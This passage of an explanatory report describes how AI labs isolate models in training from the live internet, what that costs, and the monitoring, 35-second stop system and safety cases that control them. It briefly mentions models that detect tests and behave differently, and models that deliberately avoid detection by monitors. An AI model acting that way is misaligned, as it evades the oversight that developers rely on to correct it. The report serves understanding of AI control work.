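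2. It types a search into its browser, and an index inside the boundary returns a list of stored pages.
3. The model opens some of the pages, follows links between them and gives an answer.
4. A program compares the answer with the correct one and rewards the model if they match.

The model can learn to choose search terms, compare sources and recognise when a page lacks the answer. It can also write code and run it with stored software libraries. In a simulated shop or e-mail program, it can learn to fill in forms and press buttons without ordering anything or writing to a real person.

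For some purposes, stored pages are better than live ones. Training repeats similar tasks many times, and if a real museum changed its opening hours between two attempts, the training process could reward the wrong answer. Stored pages stay the same, which also makes test scores easier to compare. Safety researchers can let a model finish a harmful action in a simulated application and study what it does next, whereas on a real website they would have to stop it.

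However, a stored copy lacks live services. A hotel's real booking site might sell the last room while the model is entering the guest's name, or reject a valid bank card. Developers can simulate only the problems they think of. The copy also lacks current information. If the developers saved it in September, the model can't practise finding out what happened in October or noticing that a page has gone out of date since yesterday.

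Environments cut off from the internet also lack real people. Developers can have a second language model play a seller or a customer-service worker, but it may be more patient and predictable than a person. A model that learned to negotiate with it might do badly with a seller who lies about a competing offer or stops replying.

Gaps in the collection are also a problem, especially for tasks that need several pages. If the collection holds 90% of the pages that models look for, and each page is equally likely to be missing, a task that needs five pages will have all of them only 59% of the time. With 99% of the pages, the figure rises to 95%. Developers can choose tasks whose pages they have stored, but then the model gets less practice at unusual searches.

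A capable model may also detect that it is offline, for example because no page mentions anything after a certain date. If it behaves better or worse when it detects a test, the results will be a poor guide to its behaviour on the live web. The proposal for general-purpose AI modelled on camera networks had the same difficulty, since it needed a simulator that the AI couldn't distinguish from reality.

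### What the isolation costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the source of the August remark about "great cost and delays", gives no sum of money. The available figures cover only some of the costs:

| Cost | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, for reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, for training and testing its most capable models |
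| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
| OpenAI's continuous search for weaknesses | "Substantial" computing power, with no number |
| Building the offline web | None |
| Anthropic's evaluations dropped or moved offline | None |
| Ability lost by training offline | None |

Cutting off internet access most affects reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text and can use stored text.

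The two pauses add up to 25 days, but they covered different work, and we can't attribute all of the lost time to isolation. OpenAI also used the summer pause to extend its monitoring. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents search its research systems for weaknesses, so at least some of its computers were doing useful work. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining new models doesn't belong in the total, because InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided on the delay independently of any security incidents.

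The restrictions also delayed work outside the main training runs. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, which probably reduced the disruption to that research but left other projects waiting longer.

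The monitoring figure is easier to interpret. If a training run needs 1,000 processors to run the model, checking its behaviour takes the equivalent of about 200 more. OpenAI says the actual amount varies a lot between jobs. Unlike a pause, monitoring continues for as long as the company trains models. But OpenAI would need to monitor the models at least as closely if they were online.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline. Losing these evaluations hurts safety as well as research. A model that is no longer tested on live websites can't do damage there during a test, but its developers also learn less about what it would do for a customer. And if a company stops using a public test, outsiders lose one way to compare its models with those of other companies.

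The most important unknown is whether models trained offline become less capable. To find out, a company could train two copies of the same model, one with the live web and one with the stored copy, and give both the same live tasks. Without that comparison, the main evidence is OpenAI's own statement that models don't need the internet for training or for most testing. The claim is plausible, because many browsing skills don't depend on whether a page is live. OpenAI also sells agents that use the web, so it has a strong reason to avoid a method that would make them much worse. But it adopted the rule under pressure after several incidents, so it may accept a greater loss of capability than it otherwise would.

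A company that restricts its own training can also fall behind its rivals. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its 11-day pause in September as a reason for common safety standards, but didn't quantify it. OpenAI had an interest in emphasising the disadvantage because it wanted rules that would also bind its competitors. Still, a competitor that keeps training during an 11-day pause clearly gains some advantage.

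### Physically separating the data centres

OpenAI isolates its models with software and network controls. A stronger option is an air gap, in which a data centre has no connection to the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then essentially have to work at the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they were built. He thought this would impose a very large overhead, which he did not quantify, and wasn't sure the security benefits would justify it if only one company did it.

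It would be hard to do research this way. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco changes a training task ten times a day, and each change takes minutes over a network connection. If the data centre were in Iowa and air-gapped, the researcher would have to move there or send every change to someone who works there, and a person would have to check whatever enters or leaves the building. A company with several data centres would also have to divide its researchers among them or limit each team to one site.

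According to UNN, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. Software isolation that was secure one day may therefore have a gap the next because somebody added a tool. OpenAI also kept some connections after July for measurements, logs and checking who was using its systems. But *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that the engineer considered the problem solvable.

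Adler's doubt about acting alone is reasonable from the company's point of view. An air gap at OpenAI would protect the public from OpenAI's models in training, but not from those of a rival that stayed connected to the internet. If every leading developer had to build one, none would fall as far behind the others, although research would still be slower and more expensive for all of them.

### Models go back online after training

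OpenAI's rule applies to research and Anthropic's to internal evaluations, so both companies can still sell agents that browse the web, use online services and send messages. These products rely on other safeguards, such as the security layers around language-model agents. ETV Bharat mentions Dots as an example of the agents that many of OpenAI's new models will power.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* justifies the difference by noting that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. That is a good reason to restrict them more tightly. But a model trained only on stored pages will first use the live web after training, with any bad habits the offline tests missed.

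OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company and release to customers. Training was still offline at that date. But once a model is in use inside the company, employees can give it wider access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal systems, even before its release to customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety measures slow releases but said they make it more confident about proceeding.

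The company also built a way to stop research jobs quickly. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system that gives each job an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model first checks whether the job still has permission. If someone or something orders the job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission. Individual researchers' code can't override Control Room, so the fallback is independent of the less trusted part, as with the switching rule in the Simplex architecture.

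Stopping is also a much safer fallback here than in an aircraft or an operating theatre, because a stopped training run wastes time and computing power but doesn't injure anyone.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, which could be nearly an hour after worrying activity is detected. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the job unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports a faster response in one case, where the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The automatic stop works only if monitoring detects the connection, so the network controls still have to block most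 attempts.

### What would justify restoring access

OpenAI had not relaxed its training rule by 18 November. It has said it will keep the rule until it believes its safeguards are adequate, and that its decision reflects the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Anthropic extended its restriction in October, and its condition for lifting it also concerns evidence. In these statements, neither company set a date or measurable target for ending its restriction, so outsiders can't easily tell how close either is to meeting its condition.

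The Tribune reports that when Anthropic tested its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour on the cases it had already reported, they stopped every one. This is some early evidence that the tools work, but Anthropic's engineers may have designed them with those cases in mind. New cases would be more informative, although, as with random checks of an Oracle's answers, even thousands without a miss would give little protection against a model that deliberately avoided detection.

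Switching off live access also makes new cases harder to collect. Anthropic is still reviewing records of its models' behaviour in evaluations, training and internal use, and may find more incidents from before the cut-off. It can write new cases for a simulated web, or restore access for a few closely watched tests. Those tests would give the most realistic evidence but would expose real websites to some risk.

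OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases of the kind used in aviation as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. These documents also include the results of the company's large-scale searches for weaknesses. The same process could support a decision to restore internet access, but OpenAI would have to show that its monitoring could handle the live web.

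That may become harder with each new model. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would make reliable monitoring the main test before developers cross a first agreed limit on ability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI chose this test because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A monitoring system good enough to restore access for today's models might therefore be inadequate for the next ones, and OpenAI would have to test it again before letting those models train online.
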